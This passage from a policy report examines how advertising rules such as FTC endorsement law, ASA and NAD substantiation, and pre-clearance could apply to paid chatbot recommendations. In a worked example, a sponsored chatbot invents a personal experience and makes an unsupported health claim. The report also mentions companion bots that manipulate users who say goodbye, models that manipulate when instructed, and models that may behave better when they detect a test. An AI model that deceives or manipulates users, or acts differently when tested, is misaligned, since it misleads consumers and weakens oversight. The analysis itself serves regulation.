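Breaking the Guides does not by itself lead to a fine. But courts can impose civil penalties on businesses that knowingly violate the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), which took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule bans reviews and testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also bans buying reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, certain undisclosed reviews by company insiders, company-controlled review sites that falsely claim to be independent, some ways of suppressing bad reviews, and the trade in fake followers.

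The rule does not cover the most common influencer problem, which is failure to disclose a relationship with a brand. FTC staff confirm that Section 5 and the Guides still govern those disclosures. The rule also does not ban AI-generated avatars, as long as the testimonials they deliver are genuine.

On 22 December 2025, FTC staff sent letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations. In the *Warning Letter* (2025), staff told each recipient to stop any prohibited conduct and reply within five business days, and warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation if a lawsuit follows. By then, the agency had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). That case, against Growth Cave, mainly concerned false earnings claims, but the FTC also alleged that people had given testimonials without revealing that they worked for the company. One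 case and ten letters in fourteen months is little enforcement for a market as large as American online reviews, though enforcement of new rules often starts slowly.

The FTC has withdrawn its best-known order on AI-written reviews. The order applied to Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with an option for generating testimonials and reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that the FTC sued Rytr in September 2024, alleging that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and that the option's "likely only use" was to help people deceive customers. In December 2024, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any such service. Two commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, who later became the agency's chair, argued that the order "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers" (quoted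 in Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*).

Under Ferguson, the FTC concluded that the facts alleged against Rytr had never amounted to a violation of Section 5. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* adds that the agency found that the order did not benefit consumers and unduly burdened AI innovation, and that setting it aside was the agency's first action under the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

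The dissenters reasonably objected that the ban was too broad, since a satisfied customer who writes badly might want help with an honest review. It is harder to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The reversal protects companies whose tools others misuse. A developer that accepts money to recommend shoes is in a different position, because it would be deceiving people itself.

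### How often influencers disclose

The best evidence on how often endorsement rules are obeyed comes from Britain. The ASA's *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* (2025) used a random sample of 212 Instagram and TikTok accounts from a database of British influencers, with similar numbers at each level of popularity from 50,000 followers to more than two million. ASA staff captured 31,998 pieces of content in 2024 and assessed 3,734 of them. An AI model discarded 1,715 that were unlikely to be advertising, and human reviewers checked the rest. The reviewers judged 769 to be advertisements, of which 438 (57%) were adequately disclosed.

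The ASA also rechecked 122 Instagram accounts that it had monitored for an earlier report, and later examined travel influencers in *Travel Influencer Disclosure* (2026). The European Commission and consumer authorities from 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland carried out a broader check. ICPEN, an international network of consumer protection agencies, published the results in *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities finds that online influencers rarely disclose commercial content* (2024).

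| Source | What was counted | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASA, first report, 2021 | Advertisements on 122 Instagram accounts that had attracted complaints | Mostly Stories, checked by hand | 35% disclosed |
| ASA, 2024 | Advertisements on the same 122 accounts | Captured automatically | 49% disclosed |
| ASA, 2024 | Advertisements on randomly chosen accounts | 769 advertisements | 57% disclosed |
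| ASA, November 2025 | Travel advertisements | 276 advertisements from a curated sample | 20% disclosed |
| ICPEN, 2024 | Influencers who disclosed systematically | 576 influencers | 20% |

These figures do not form a trend. The ASA changed its method between the counts that produced 35% and 49%, and the accounts published about a third as many Stories in the second period. The ASA had also chosen the accounts because people had complained about them, and accounts chosen when their compliance is unusually poor tend to improve later even without enforcement. The ASA's monitoring and enforcement may still explain part of the rise, as it claims.

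The drop to 20% in travel is no better evidence of decline, because the ASA chose that sector for its poor results in 2024 and deliberately included specialist travel influencers. The European figure counts people rather than posts, so an influencer who disclosed nine advertisements out of ten would presumably still fail. The share of posts disclosed could therefore be much higher.

The 57% figure may somewhat overstate compliance. The reviewers recognised undisclosed advertisements by clues such as discount codes, trackable links and known brand partnerships, so they would have missed a paid endorsement that left no clue. The ASA also gave advertisers the benefit of the doubt when its past rulings did not settle a case. Some errors probably went the other way, with sincere praise counted as advertising. The sample excluded accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers.

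Academic estimates of compliance are lower still. In *Endorsements on Social Media*, Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty (2018) searched YouTube and Pinterest for affiliate links, which earn the poster a commission, and found that only about one in ten came with a disclosure. Affiliate links are visible in the post, so counting them required little judgment. In *How Much Influencer Marketing Is Undisclosed?*, Daniel Ershov, Yanting He and Stephan Seiler estimated that 96% of sponsored posts about brands on Twitter carried no disclosure, and that this share fell only slightly over time despite stronger enforcement. They had to infer which posts were sponsored, so their figure depends on how accurately they did so. Both studies cover different platforms and years from the ASA's work, so they do not contradict it.

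### Why so many advertisements go undisclosed

In the ASA's 2024 study, 82% of the inadequately disclosed advertisements had no label of any kind. In the travel sample, 69% of all advertisements had none, and only 11% had a label that was inadequate or too hard to see. Vague wording gets much of the blame but is a smaller part of the problem. Influencers write "gifted", "collab" or "PR trip", which the ASA has ruled inadequate, and FTC staff also consider "gifted" on its own unclear. In the European check, 38% of influencers did not use the platforms' own labels, and many of them used words such as "collaboration" instead. Better guidance would help these influencers, but it would not solve most of the problem.

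Ignorance of the rules must explain some of this. Anyone can become an influencer, and a person who accepts a free hotel room may not think of the resulting post as an advertisement. The authorities in the European check judged that 78% of the influencers were running a commercial activity, but only 36% had registered as traders. If ignorance were the main cause, though, the biggest accounts should comply more often than the small ones, because they often have agents and lawyers. The ASA found no significant difference by number of followers, although it thinks a larger study is needed to settle the question.

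Money is a more convincing explanation for missing disclosures. Eisend and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that disclosure lowers people's opinion of both the brand and the source. This puts an influencer who discloses at a disadvantage to a rival who doesn't, and gives the brand little reason to insist on disclosure.

The chance of getting caught is also low. In the ASA's random sample, about 9% of the content assessed was advertising without adequate disclosure. At that rate, everything the ASA captured from those 212 accounts over about three months would include roughly 2,800 such advertisements. In all of 2024, the ASA received 3,566 complaints about advertising by all influencers in the country. The better an advertisement passes for a sincere opinion, the less likely people are to complain about it.

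The ASA says compliance shows signs of improvement but remains below what it expects. It has published guidance and a self-help tool, brought the influencers' trade body into CAP, and begun naming persistent offenders. It adds that new influencers may know the rules less well. Complaints about influencers rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, while spending on influencer advertising more than tripled between 2019 and 2023. The slower growth in complaints is consistent with some improvement, although people may have grown tired of complaining.

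### The chatbot as an endorser

The FTC's Endorsement Guides do not apply when a chatbot recommends a shoe and nobody has paid for the recommendation, just as they do not apply to a customer who praises dog food she bought herself. If the manufacturer pays, the recommendation looks very much like an endorsement, because users are likely to take it as the view of someone other than the manufacturer. Since 2023, the endorser need only appear to be an individual or institution.

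A model cannot pay a fine or change its own training, so an endorser's duties would have to fall on the company that operates it. The headphone example supports this reading. When a commenter asked what a ranking website had to do with endorsements, the FTC replied that the website endorses the products it reviews, and the FTC holds the site's operator liable. An assistant on a shoe manufacturer's own website is closer to the announcer in the painkiller commercial.

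Most of the ties that a chatbot developer could have with a seller already have a close counterpart in the FTC's material.

| Tie to the seller | Closest FTC example | What would follow for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The seller buys labelled advertisements beside the answers | A site that sells advertising space next to its own product reviews | No further disclosure, if buying space does not affect the answers |
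| Commission on sales | A coffee blogger with affiliate links | Disclose it with the recommendation |
| A fee for a higher position in the answer | The headphone ranking site | Stop, because disclosure is inadequate |
| The developer owns part of the seller | The doctor with a share in the anti-snoring company | Disclose it |
| The developer makes the product | An influencer who promotes their own brand | Disclose it unless it is obvious |

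FTC staff would let the review site in the first row omit a disclosure only if ad purchases have no effect on which products it reviews, what it writes about them or how prominently it places them. A chatbot whose developer sells advertising would have to meet the same three conditions to omit one.

Ownership is more complicated than the table shows. Large technology companies hold stakes in several AI developers and also sell phones, software and groceries. If an assistant recommended a phone made by one of its developer's investors, the relationship might well affect how users judged the advice. But the Guides cover advertising messages, and a recommendation that the investor neither paid for nor requested may not be one. The FTC has not settled this, and a code for developers could require disclosure either way.

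An assistant that recommends its developer's own products raises a similar problem. Users hardly need to be told that ChatGPT and its paid plans come from the same company, but they might need a disclosure if they asked an assistant to compare several AI subscriptions and it ranked its developer's first. The fake review rule could apply, because it forbids a business to misrepresent that an "organization, or entity" it controls gives independent opinions on a category of products that includes its own. FTC staff interpret this provision as covering more than websites. Nobody has applied it to a chatbot, but a developer that advertised its assistant as an impartial judge of AI assistants would be taking a legal risk.

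The FTC's staff guidance also covers what endorsers write about competitors. A skincare influencer who has a deal with one brand must disclose it when criticising another. Applied to a chatbot, the same rule would require it to disclose a sponsorship when it gives caveats about unsponsored products. A label on only the sponsored product would not cover those caveats.

### One recommendation, worked through

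In an invented example, someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for running shoes suited to long distances. It replies, "I'd go for the Stride 4. I love how light it feels, and it prevents knee injuries. The Corran 2 is cheaper, but some runners find the heel stiff." The chatbot's developer receives 8% of each sale made through the link, or $9.60 on the $120 Stride 4. The developer has no arrangement with the maker of the Corran 2.

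1. The reply is an endorsement. Through the commission, the developer is promoting the shoe for its seller, and the user will probably take the advice as the chatbot's own assessment.
2. The commission is a material connection. It could affect how much weight the user gives the advice, and at least a significant minority of users would probably not expect it.
3. Somebody has to find out whether the commission affects the choice. An auditor could put the same question to the system 1,000 times with the commission in place and 1,000 times without it. If the Stride 4 came first in about 310 answers both times, disclosure would be enough. If it came first in 640 answers with the commission and 310 without, the developer would be running the headphone site, and no label would make the answer acceptable.
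4. Assuming the commission makes no difference, the answer itself should state something like "We earn a commission if you buy the Stride 4 through this link." A notice in the settings menu or behind an icon would not do. The disclosure should also make clear that the commission exists when the chatbot criticises the Corran 2, which a sentence at the start of the reply would probably achieve.
5. "I love how light it feels" has to go, because the chatbot has never worn the shoe. The claim about knee injuries needs evidence, as it would if the manufacturer had made it.
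6. The developer, as endorser, must make the disclosure. The manufacturer should require it in the contract, test a range of answers and stop paying if the developer does not correct the faults. A company that arranged the commission for both of them could be liable as an intermediary if it knew or should have known about the missing disclosure.

A regulator could never apply the third step to a human blogger, who cannot write the same review again without knowing about the money. The step works well if the developer carries out the paid arrangement through an instruction to the model that can be removed. If the developer has trained the preference into the model, there may be no unpaid version to compare, and the auditor would need an earlier version or the training records. The test depends on the developer's cooperation in both cases.

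If a shopping app built its assistant on another company's model and inserted its own sponsors, the app would be the endorser. The model's developer would be closer to a social media platform, or to Rytr, and the current FTC seems unlikely to pursue the developer for what its customers do.

### A few developers instead of thousands of influencers

The European authorities needed staff from 24 countries to check 576 influencers, and they marked 358 for further investigation. Each investigation can correct only one person's posts, and that person has to remember to disclose each time. A handful of companies supply the chatbots that most people use, and each company could make a single change that automatically adds a disclosure to every paid recommendation its chatbot makes. These companies are also easy to find, have compliance departments, and cannot claim to be new to business.

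This is a substantial advantage. It removes two of the likely reasons for low compliance, ignorance of the rules and the number of people to monitor, but not the financial one. A developer that disclosed its commissions might lose sales to one that did not, as an influencer does, and the sums would be far larger. A developer could also afford to contest a ruling for years.

Undisclosed advertising would be harder to detect in a chatbot's answers than in influencers' posts. The ASA could produce its figures because influencers publish their posts and many of the undisclosed advertisements contained a discount code or link that identified them as advertising. A commission might leave a trace in a chatbot's link, but a flat fee for favourable treatment would leave none, so outsiders could not calculate a compliance rate for such fees from the answers alone.

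AI assistants may not stay in the hands of a few large developers. Freely available models already let small shops, apps and websites run their own assistants, and a sponsor can pay any of them to favour its products. If shopping advice moves to thousands of such assistants, regulators will have to police a crowd much like the influencers on Instagram. The case for settling the rules with the large developers first is that their contracts could require every business that builds on their models to disclose its sponsors. Advertisers have a similar duty to instruct and monitor their influencers, and disclosure rates suggest that many neglect it. A developer willing to lose the revenue could at least cut off a customer that ignored the requirement.

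## Proof before publication and judgment after it

A chatbot can disclose its commission on the Stride 4 and still falsely claim that the shoe prevents knee injuries. Advertising codes guard against false claims mainly through substantiation, the rule that an advertiser must hold evidence for a factual claim before publishing it.

### The burden of proof

In July 2023 Air France ran a Google advertisement inviting people to "travel better and sustainably". When the ASA questioned the claim, the company gave no substantive response, and the ASA ruled against it. Under an advertising code, an advertiser that cannot produce evidence for its claim loses, whereas in most disputes the accuser has to prove the accusation.

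This rule makes sense when one side knows much more than the other. A mattress company can pay for a trial of its claim about back pain, but a customer can't. The rule also means a self-regulatory body with a small budget doesn't have to run the trial itself.

American law requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for their claims, and the amount of evidence this takes depends on the claim. The FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation lists the factors that determine what is reasonable, including the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. For health claims, a reasonable basis means "competent and reliable scientific evidence", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Obvious opinion needs no proof, so a shoe company can call its shoes beautiful.

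The evidence also has to fit the claim. If an advertiser describes a product as "clinically proven", NAD expects the trial to have tested the same formula at the same dose, on the kind of people the advertisement targets. Davis+Gilbert's *Inside NAD 2025* (2025) describes a case in which the advertiser of Boka oral care products submitted many studies, but none had tested the products themselves, and NAD found the claims unsupported. Advertisers must also be able to prove every reasonable reading of their words. A pension provider that called itself the "#1 Retirement Partner" had to clarify the phrase because customers could reasonably understand it in two ways.

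### Checks before publication

British advertisers can ask for an opinion before they publish. CAP's Copy Advice team comments on drafts, or just ideas, for posters, websites, social media and other non-broadcast advertising. ASA and CAP report that the team answered 4,343 queries in 2025. In the second half of that year, it answered 99.2% of queries within 24 hours, according to CAP's *Visual Reporting H2 2025*.

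The standard service is free, but the ASA now also sells guaranteed response times, from £150 including tax for an answer within 48 hours to £600 for one within four hours. Few companies would pay for a 48-hour answer if the free one still arrived the next day, so the ASA presumably expects the free service to slow down. Answers from either service do not bind the ASA, which can still rule against an advertisement that the team thought acceptable.

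Television has a stricter system called pre-clearance. Clearcast, a company owned by the commercial broadcasters, checks every advertisement against the code before it is broadcast. In 2025 it considered more than 26,000 scripts and over 103,000 filmed advertisements. Broadcasters help fund the standard service, so advertisers do not pay for it directly. For faster clearance, Clearcast charges £660 plus VAT for a package covering the script, rough cut and final film, or £1,320 plus VAT to approve a final film within two hours.

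Few cleared advertisements later lose a case. The ASA published 21 rulings on television advertisements in 2025 and upheld complaints in 15 of them. ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* puts those 15 at 0.03% of the advertisements that Clearcast saw in 2024. That implies about 50,000 advertisements, around half of Clearcast's own figure for filmed advertisements in 2025, probably because the two organisations count repeat submissions differently. The share is tiny with either total, but it includes only problems that reached a formal ruling.

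Disagreements between the ASA and Clearcast were usually about whether the advertisement gave a misleading impression, and less often about whether the evidence was good enough. Checking a claim against a file of studies seems easier than predicting how viewers will understand it. A check on a chatbot would probably have the same weakness.

Online advertisements need no clearance, yet they account for most of the ASA's work. The ASA handled 18,077 cases about online advertising in 2025, compared with 3,840 about television. Its monitoring system scanned 59.6 million online advertisements that year, so the Copy Advice team received about one query for every 14,000 of them. Companies that ask for advice are also likely to be more careful than those that don't.

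Clearcast now offers two checks for online advertising, an AI tool called iClear and a staff review that costs £350 plus VAT. Advertisers have to pay for both because online advertising has no equivalent of the broadcasters' funding, according to The Media Leader's *Clearcast expands into digital advertising with AI pre-screening tools and services*.

Pre-clearance works on television because a few broadcasters control what is shown and can refuse anything Clearcast has not approved. OpenAI has the same control over advertisements in ChatGPT. One staff review for each of its 100,000 advertisers, at Clearcast's price, would cost about £35 million in total, a few per cent of the $1 billion a year that its advertising business was earning by August 2026. Most advertisers would need more than one review, but cost alone is not a strong objection to checking advertisements before they appear in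 a chatbot.

### An ASA case and its review

Few ASA cases go from complaint to published ruling, as the mattress company's did. In 2025 the ASA dealt with 26,258 cases and published 298 rulings after formal investigations, about one for every 88 cases. Cost is part of the reason. The ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives* gives an average cost of £62 for a case that needs no investigation, £325 for an informal investigation and £1,227 for a formal one, which was 36% more than in 2024.

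Formal investigations used to be more common. *Independent Audit of the ASA's Commitment to Good Regulation* (Paraskeva, 2017) reports 606 in 2016, about 3.5% of the caseload. Closing minor cases informally saves everyone time but produces no reasoned decision for other advertisers to learn from.

A company or complainant that disagrees with a ruling normally has 21 days to ask the Independent Reviewer to look at it. The request must point to a substantial flaw in the ruling or the process, or to new evidence. The Reviewer reads the file and can have the ASA investigate further, but cannot overturn the ruling. If the Reviewer thinks the ruling is flawed, the case returns to the same Council that made it. Before recommending this, the Reviewer consults the chairs of the ASA and of the body that collects the advertising levy.

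Some companies told Paraskeva that this process was too narrow and objected that they could not give oral evidence at any stage. They also doubted that ASA staff had enough technical expertise and complained of factual errors in draft recommendations. Paraskeva, whose audit the ASA had commissioned, reached a favourable verdict overall and thought that some of the hostility came from misinformation. The complaint about expertise would be more serious for AI. A developer might defend its chatbot with thousands of test conversations and a statistical analysis, and the ASA would need someone who could find the faults in both.

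### Microsoft's Copilot before NAD

A competitor, consumer or public interest group can bring a case to NAD, and NAD can open one itself. NAD opened its own case on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and decided it in 2025.

NAD starts by telling the advertiser which claims are in question. The advertiser normally has 15 business days to respond with its evidence. If a competitor brought the case, the competitor then has 10 business days to reply, and the advertiser has another 10 for a final response. Each side can also meet separately with NAD's lawyers. The advertiser can ask NAD to keep its trade secrets from the competitor. For single-issue disputes, NAD offers a shorter process called Fast-Track SWIFT, in which it aims to decide within 20 business days.

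Microsoft had advertised that Copilot made people more productive, citing a study in which 67% to 75% of users said it did, depending on how long they had used it. NAD accepted that the study showed users felt more productive, but found that this did not support an objective claim that they were. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the case without naming the company. People can misjudge their own productivity, as experienced programmers did in a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR. They believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer.

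NAD also found that Microsoft needed to disclose limits on what the assistant could do, and that other claims were supported. Microsoft disagreed with part of the decision but agreed to follow NAD's recommendations.

NAD has handled several other AI cases in the same way. Google unlisted a video that made its Gemini model look faster and easier to use than it was. NAD found that Apple should have disclosed that some of its advertised AI features were not available at launch. These cases show that ordinary rules of proof work well for advertisements about AI products, but none of them concerned what an AI system told its users.

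Microsoft could have appealed to the National Advertising Review Board instead of accepting the decision. Advertisers have a right to appeal, while challengers need permission from the Board's chair. An appeal can be fairly quick. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain T-Mobile Claims Supported, Recommends Modifications to Others* (2026) announced on 8 January that T-Mobile would appeal against a decision in a case AT&T had brought. By 9 March the Board had recommended that T-Mobile modify or drop claims about its satellite service, including that customers who "can see the sky" are connected, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue or Modify Certain T Satellite* (2026).

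### NAD's caseload

NAD closes fewer than 150 cases a year. The figures below come from BBB National Programs' annual reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases closed | 128 | 143 |
| All challenged claims supported | 2 | 6 |
| Some claims supported, others modified or dropped | 26 | 28 |
| Challenged claims modified or dropped | 60 | 58 |
| Closed for administrative reasons | 8 | 19 |
| Checks on compliance with an earlier decision | 24 | 24 |
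| Referred to the government, apart from compliance checks | 8 | 8 |
| Appeals filed | 10 | 7 |

Advertisers successfully defended every challenged claim in only eight cases in two years. This partly reflects the burden of proof, but competitors also pay to bring a case and presumably choose ones they expect to win. Some advertisers drop a claim when NAD contacts them, so the remaining cases did not all end with a finding that a claim was misleading.

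BBB National Programs reports an appeal rate of 8% for 2024, down from 13% the year before. Dividing the seven appeals filed in 2025 by the cases closed gives about 5%. The low rate suggests that most parties find the decisions tolerable, or at least don't think an appeal is worth the legal fees. The organization's figures for the results of appeals in 2025 are inconsistent. Its summary table counts eight decisions as upheld and none as overturned, but its list of individual panels shows six upheld, one upheld in part and one overturned.

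Cases took 20% less time on average in 2024 than the year before. BBB National Programs does not give the average in days, and its report for 2025 has no comparable figure.

### How a ruling spreads to other advertisers

The ASA and NAD issue so few rulings that they depend on other companies changing their advertisements too. The best-known evidence that they do comes from airlines. In 2023 the ASA published five rulings against airline advertisements that made misleading claims about sustainability, and the Air France ruling is part of the same project. The ASA then used its AI monitoring system to look for similar claims in about 140,000 advertisements by air travel companies. ASA's *Clearing the air* reports that the ASA found five that broke the rules, all from one advertiser, which promptly removed them. ASA and CAP's *2024 Annual Report* repeats the figure and dates the check to April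 2024.

The result is encouraging, but the 140,000 advertisements presumably included a great many that mentioned only fares and destinations, so it does not show that nearly all of the airlines' environmental claims were compliant. The ASA later examined 362,000 advertisements by travel agents from August 2024 to June 2025 and found that only 319 made any environmental claim, of which 67% probably broke the rules. Those roughly 214 advertisements were just 0.06% of the total, so counting travel agents in the same way as the airlines would also show nearly full compliance.

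The airlines' rate of breaches was still about 16 times lower, although the ASA searched their advertisements only for claims like those it had already ruled against. The airline rulings therefore probably worked on airlines, but they seem to have had much less effect on travel agents, who sell many of the same flights.

Airlines may also have complied by no longer mentioning the environment, which removes any accurate claims along with the misleading ones. AI developers might respond to a ruling in the same way, by withdrawing a promise such as "our recommendations are independent" without changing the chatbot.

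### Competitors choose the disputes

Most NAD cases begin when one company objects to another's advertising. AT&T's complaints against T-Mobile accounted for eight of the 143 cases that NAD closed in 2025, including follow-ups on compliance. Competitors are useful accusers because they know the product and can afford to test it. But they pursue claims that cost them sales, and may not challenge a practice that the whole industry shares.

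AI developers would probably challenge each other's claims about accuracy or safety. They would have little reason to challenge a companion chatbot's messages urging users not to leave, which take no customers from them, or sales pitches for paid plans if every developer uses them. NAD's own monitoring could fill some of this gap, but NAD would then both bring the cases and decide them.

Participation is also voluntary, so if a company refuses, NAD can only refer the case to the government and report the advertising to platforms and sometimes other media. A dispute in late 2025 showed how much the system depends on the goodwill of its biggest users.

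In October 2025, AT&T launched a campaign attacking T-Mobile's honesty. Its commercial showed an invented newspaper with the headline "T-Mobile Most Challenged for Deceptive Ads" (The Desk, 2025). Companies that take part in an NAD case agree not to use NAD's process and findings for promotion. On 24 October, BBB National Programs (2025) announced that AT&T had broken this rule, and demanded that the company remove the material immediately.

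Six days later AT&T (2025) sued BBB National Programs in a federal court in Texas, asking it to declare that AT&T had the right to issue its press release. AT&T argued that its statements were accurate and that the First Amendment protected them. MediaPost's *NAD Retracts Demand That AT&T Pull Ad Criticizing T-Mobile* reports that AT&T also alleged that NAD's accusations had frightened several television networks into dropping the commercial. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* adds that AT&T denied signing anything that required it to follow NAD's rules.

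T-Mobile declined to take part in a new NAD inquiry that AT&T had requested, because of the pending lawsuit. BBB National Programs referred the matter to the FTC and state attorneys general.

On 18 December, BBB National Programs retracted its demand. Its lawyers wrote that NAD's procedures did not prevent networks from showing the commercial or others like it. AT&T then dropped the suit, so no court decided whether the rule binds a company that never signed it.

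NAD's rule against advertising a competitor's defeat has a reasonable purpose, since companies would be less willing to submit to its process if rivals could use the decisions in commercials. But NAD publishes its decisions so that people know which advertisers have misled them, and it is awkward to forbid a competitor from repeating those decisions accurately.

Both companies kept using NAD for a while. T-Mobile completed its satellite appeal and lost a fast-track case it brought against Verizon, as BBB National Programs' *In Fast-Track SWIFT Challenge, National Advertising Division Finds Verizon Wireless Pricing Disclosures* (2026) describes. But in August 2026 AT&T sued T-Mobile for false advertising, and T-Mobile countersued in September (Neenan, *T-Mobile Countersuing AT&T for False Ads*, 2026). The earlier dispute may not have caused these lawsuits, but they show that large companies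 can sue when self-regulation no longer suits them.

Like the American mobile networks, the leading AI developers are few, rich and in fierce competition. A code for them should be based on a signed contract that settles in advance how each may use decisions against the others.

### Developers' tests for manipulation

Before releasing a model, some AI developers already test whether it can manipulate people. These tests resemble substantiation because the company gathers evidence first, but they are designed to detect much more serious harm.

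In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale.

To measure this, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Participants discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether it changed what people believed and did. The model manipulated when instructed to, and could change both beliefs and behaviour. But using the tactics more often did not consistently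 make it more successful, and the results varied by topic and country.

Anyone writing a code would therefore have to decide whether to prohibit manipulative tactics or their effects. Advertising regulation is a precedent for prohibiting the tactics, since the ASA judges whether an advertisement is likely to mislead and does not need to find anyone who bought the product because of it. Counting tactics in transcripts is also much cheaper than recruiting 10,000 people. But a developer could remove the listed tactics and still have a model that is just as influential.

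The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Before releasing such a model, signatories must evaluate it, decide whether the risk is acceptable and report to the European Commission's AI Office. In many cases they must also bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties behind the code are binding. The code describes the risk as distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that steers people towards a particular running shoe.

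OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its original Preparedness Framework of 2023 tracked persuasion as one of four risks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. In testing, the model's articles were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It explained that the framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for models, limits on political use and investigations of misuse, and that it thought many of the risks needed society-wide solutions.

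This reasoning is consistent, since a framework for catastrophes need not cover every harm. But as a result, OpenAI's framework had no persuasion threshold that a model must stay below before release. OpenAI later signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation for its most capable models in Europe.

Both the developers' frameworks and the EU code set a threshold far above the everyday deceptions that advertising codes deal with. Developers also design most of the tests and are the first to judge the results. An advertiser chooses its own evidence too, but must hand it over when someone complains, and an outsider decides whether it is good enough.

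### Evidence for conversations that have not happened yet

An advertiser can collect evidence for a claim because it knows the wording in advance. A chatbot's developer doesn't know in advance what its model will write, so a duty to hold evidence would have to take a different form.

For paid recommendations, the developer could keep a file of proven claims about each sponsored product and restrict the model to them. The file for the Stride 4 might contain its weight and the results of a cushioning test. The claim about knee injuries would not be in the file, so the model could not make it. A second model could compare each reply with the file before the user sees it, much as iClear checks a draft advertisement. This check is the closest equivalent to pre-clearance, and it would suit Sponsored Agents well. It would do little to prevent a reply that contains only true statements but mentions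 every fault of the Corran 2 and none of the Stride 4's.

For everything else, the developer would need evidence of how often the model breaks the rules. If it tests a random sample of conversations and finds no breach, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about three divided by the number of conversations. A clean sample of 3,000 supports a rate below one in 1,000. If the chatbot makes 10 million recommendations a week, there could still be up to 10,000 breaches in that time.

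To show a rate below one in a million, the developer would need three million clean conversations. Only automated users and judges could produce and assess that many, and they make mistakes too. A judge that wrongly flagged one good reply in 100 would flag 30,000, which people would have to check by hand.

The code would therefore have to set a tolerable error rate, which no advertising code does now. The FTC's factors offer a sensible way to choose that rate. It should be lower for pensions than for running shoes, because a false claim about a pension does more harm and better evidence is worth its cost.

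Developers would find it hard to meet NAD's requirement that evidence fit the claim. A trial of a different toothpaste did not support Boka's claims. Similarly, a test of last month's model, or of a model without the sponsor's instructions, would not support claims about the current model with those instructions. Test conversations would need to resemble real ones in length and subject. Because a model might behave better when it detects a test, the developer would also have to include samples of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy.

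The same burden of proof would be easy to apply to AI developers. A developer that accepts commissions could be required to hold the results of a test comparing its model's answers with and without the payment. If it could not produce them for the version in use, it would lose the case, as Air France did. An outsider would not need to prove bias from a handful of answers, which is often impossible.

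The same approach could cover how a companion chatbot responds when users say goodbye, even though these replies contain few factual claims to prove. When De Freitas and colleagues tested the wellness app Flourish with 200 farewells, it gave no manipulative replies, which suggests that its rate of manipulative replies to similar farewells is below about 1.5%. A developer could run this test cheaply before every release, and the code could require developers to keep the transcripts for anyone investigating a complaint.

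## Finding breaches: complaints and automated monitoring

A rule that requires proof works only if someone notices when an advertiser breaks it. For decades the ASA relied mostly on the public to notice breaches. In 2012 it spent 67% of its regulatory resources on complaints and 5% on proactive work to find problems itself, according to ASA and CAP. By the end of 2025 complaints accounted for 38% and proactive work for 45%. A regulator of chatbots would probably have to devote an even larger share to proactive work, because users are unlikely to see the worst breaches.

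### What people report

Complaints are inexpensive to collect and show a regulator what bothers people. But people can report only what they notice, and they notice an offensive picture more easily than a missing fact. *Concern for children is key driver of advertising complaints* (2024) describes an analysis of thousands of complaints to the ASA about charities' advertisements. The portrayal of children and the possible harm to children from offensive advertisements made up 46% of the grounds for complaint, and graphic content such as violence or disease another 20%.

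This pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In 2025, 26% of the complaints the ASA resolved about television and radio ads concerned offence and 15% concerned misleading claims. Outside broadcasting, 65% concerned misleading claims and 7% concerned offence. Clearcast checks factual claims before they reach television, which may explain part of the difference. People do report false claims online, but only those they recognise as false.

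Even people who have lost money rarely tell a regulator. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) used surveys of American fraud victims from 2005, 2011 and 2017. About 45% complained to someone other than family and friends, most often the seller, but only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a local body that handles consumer complaints. That rate was around 20% for debt-relief frauds and below 1% for fraudulent weight-loss products. Debt-relief customers know the service failed if their creditors are still calling, but people who don't lose weight may blame their own willpower.

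Complaints can also mislead a regulator about where the victims are. Raval's *What Determines Consumer Complaining Behavior* found that complaint rates were higher in heavily Black areas of the United States than in areas with a small Black population. But Raval's *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* compared complainants with the known victims in law enforcement cases and found that, relative to the number of victims, people in heavily minority areas complained much less than people elsewhere. The most likely explanations were low trust and weak social ties, rather than ignorance of how to complain.

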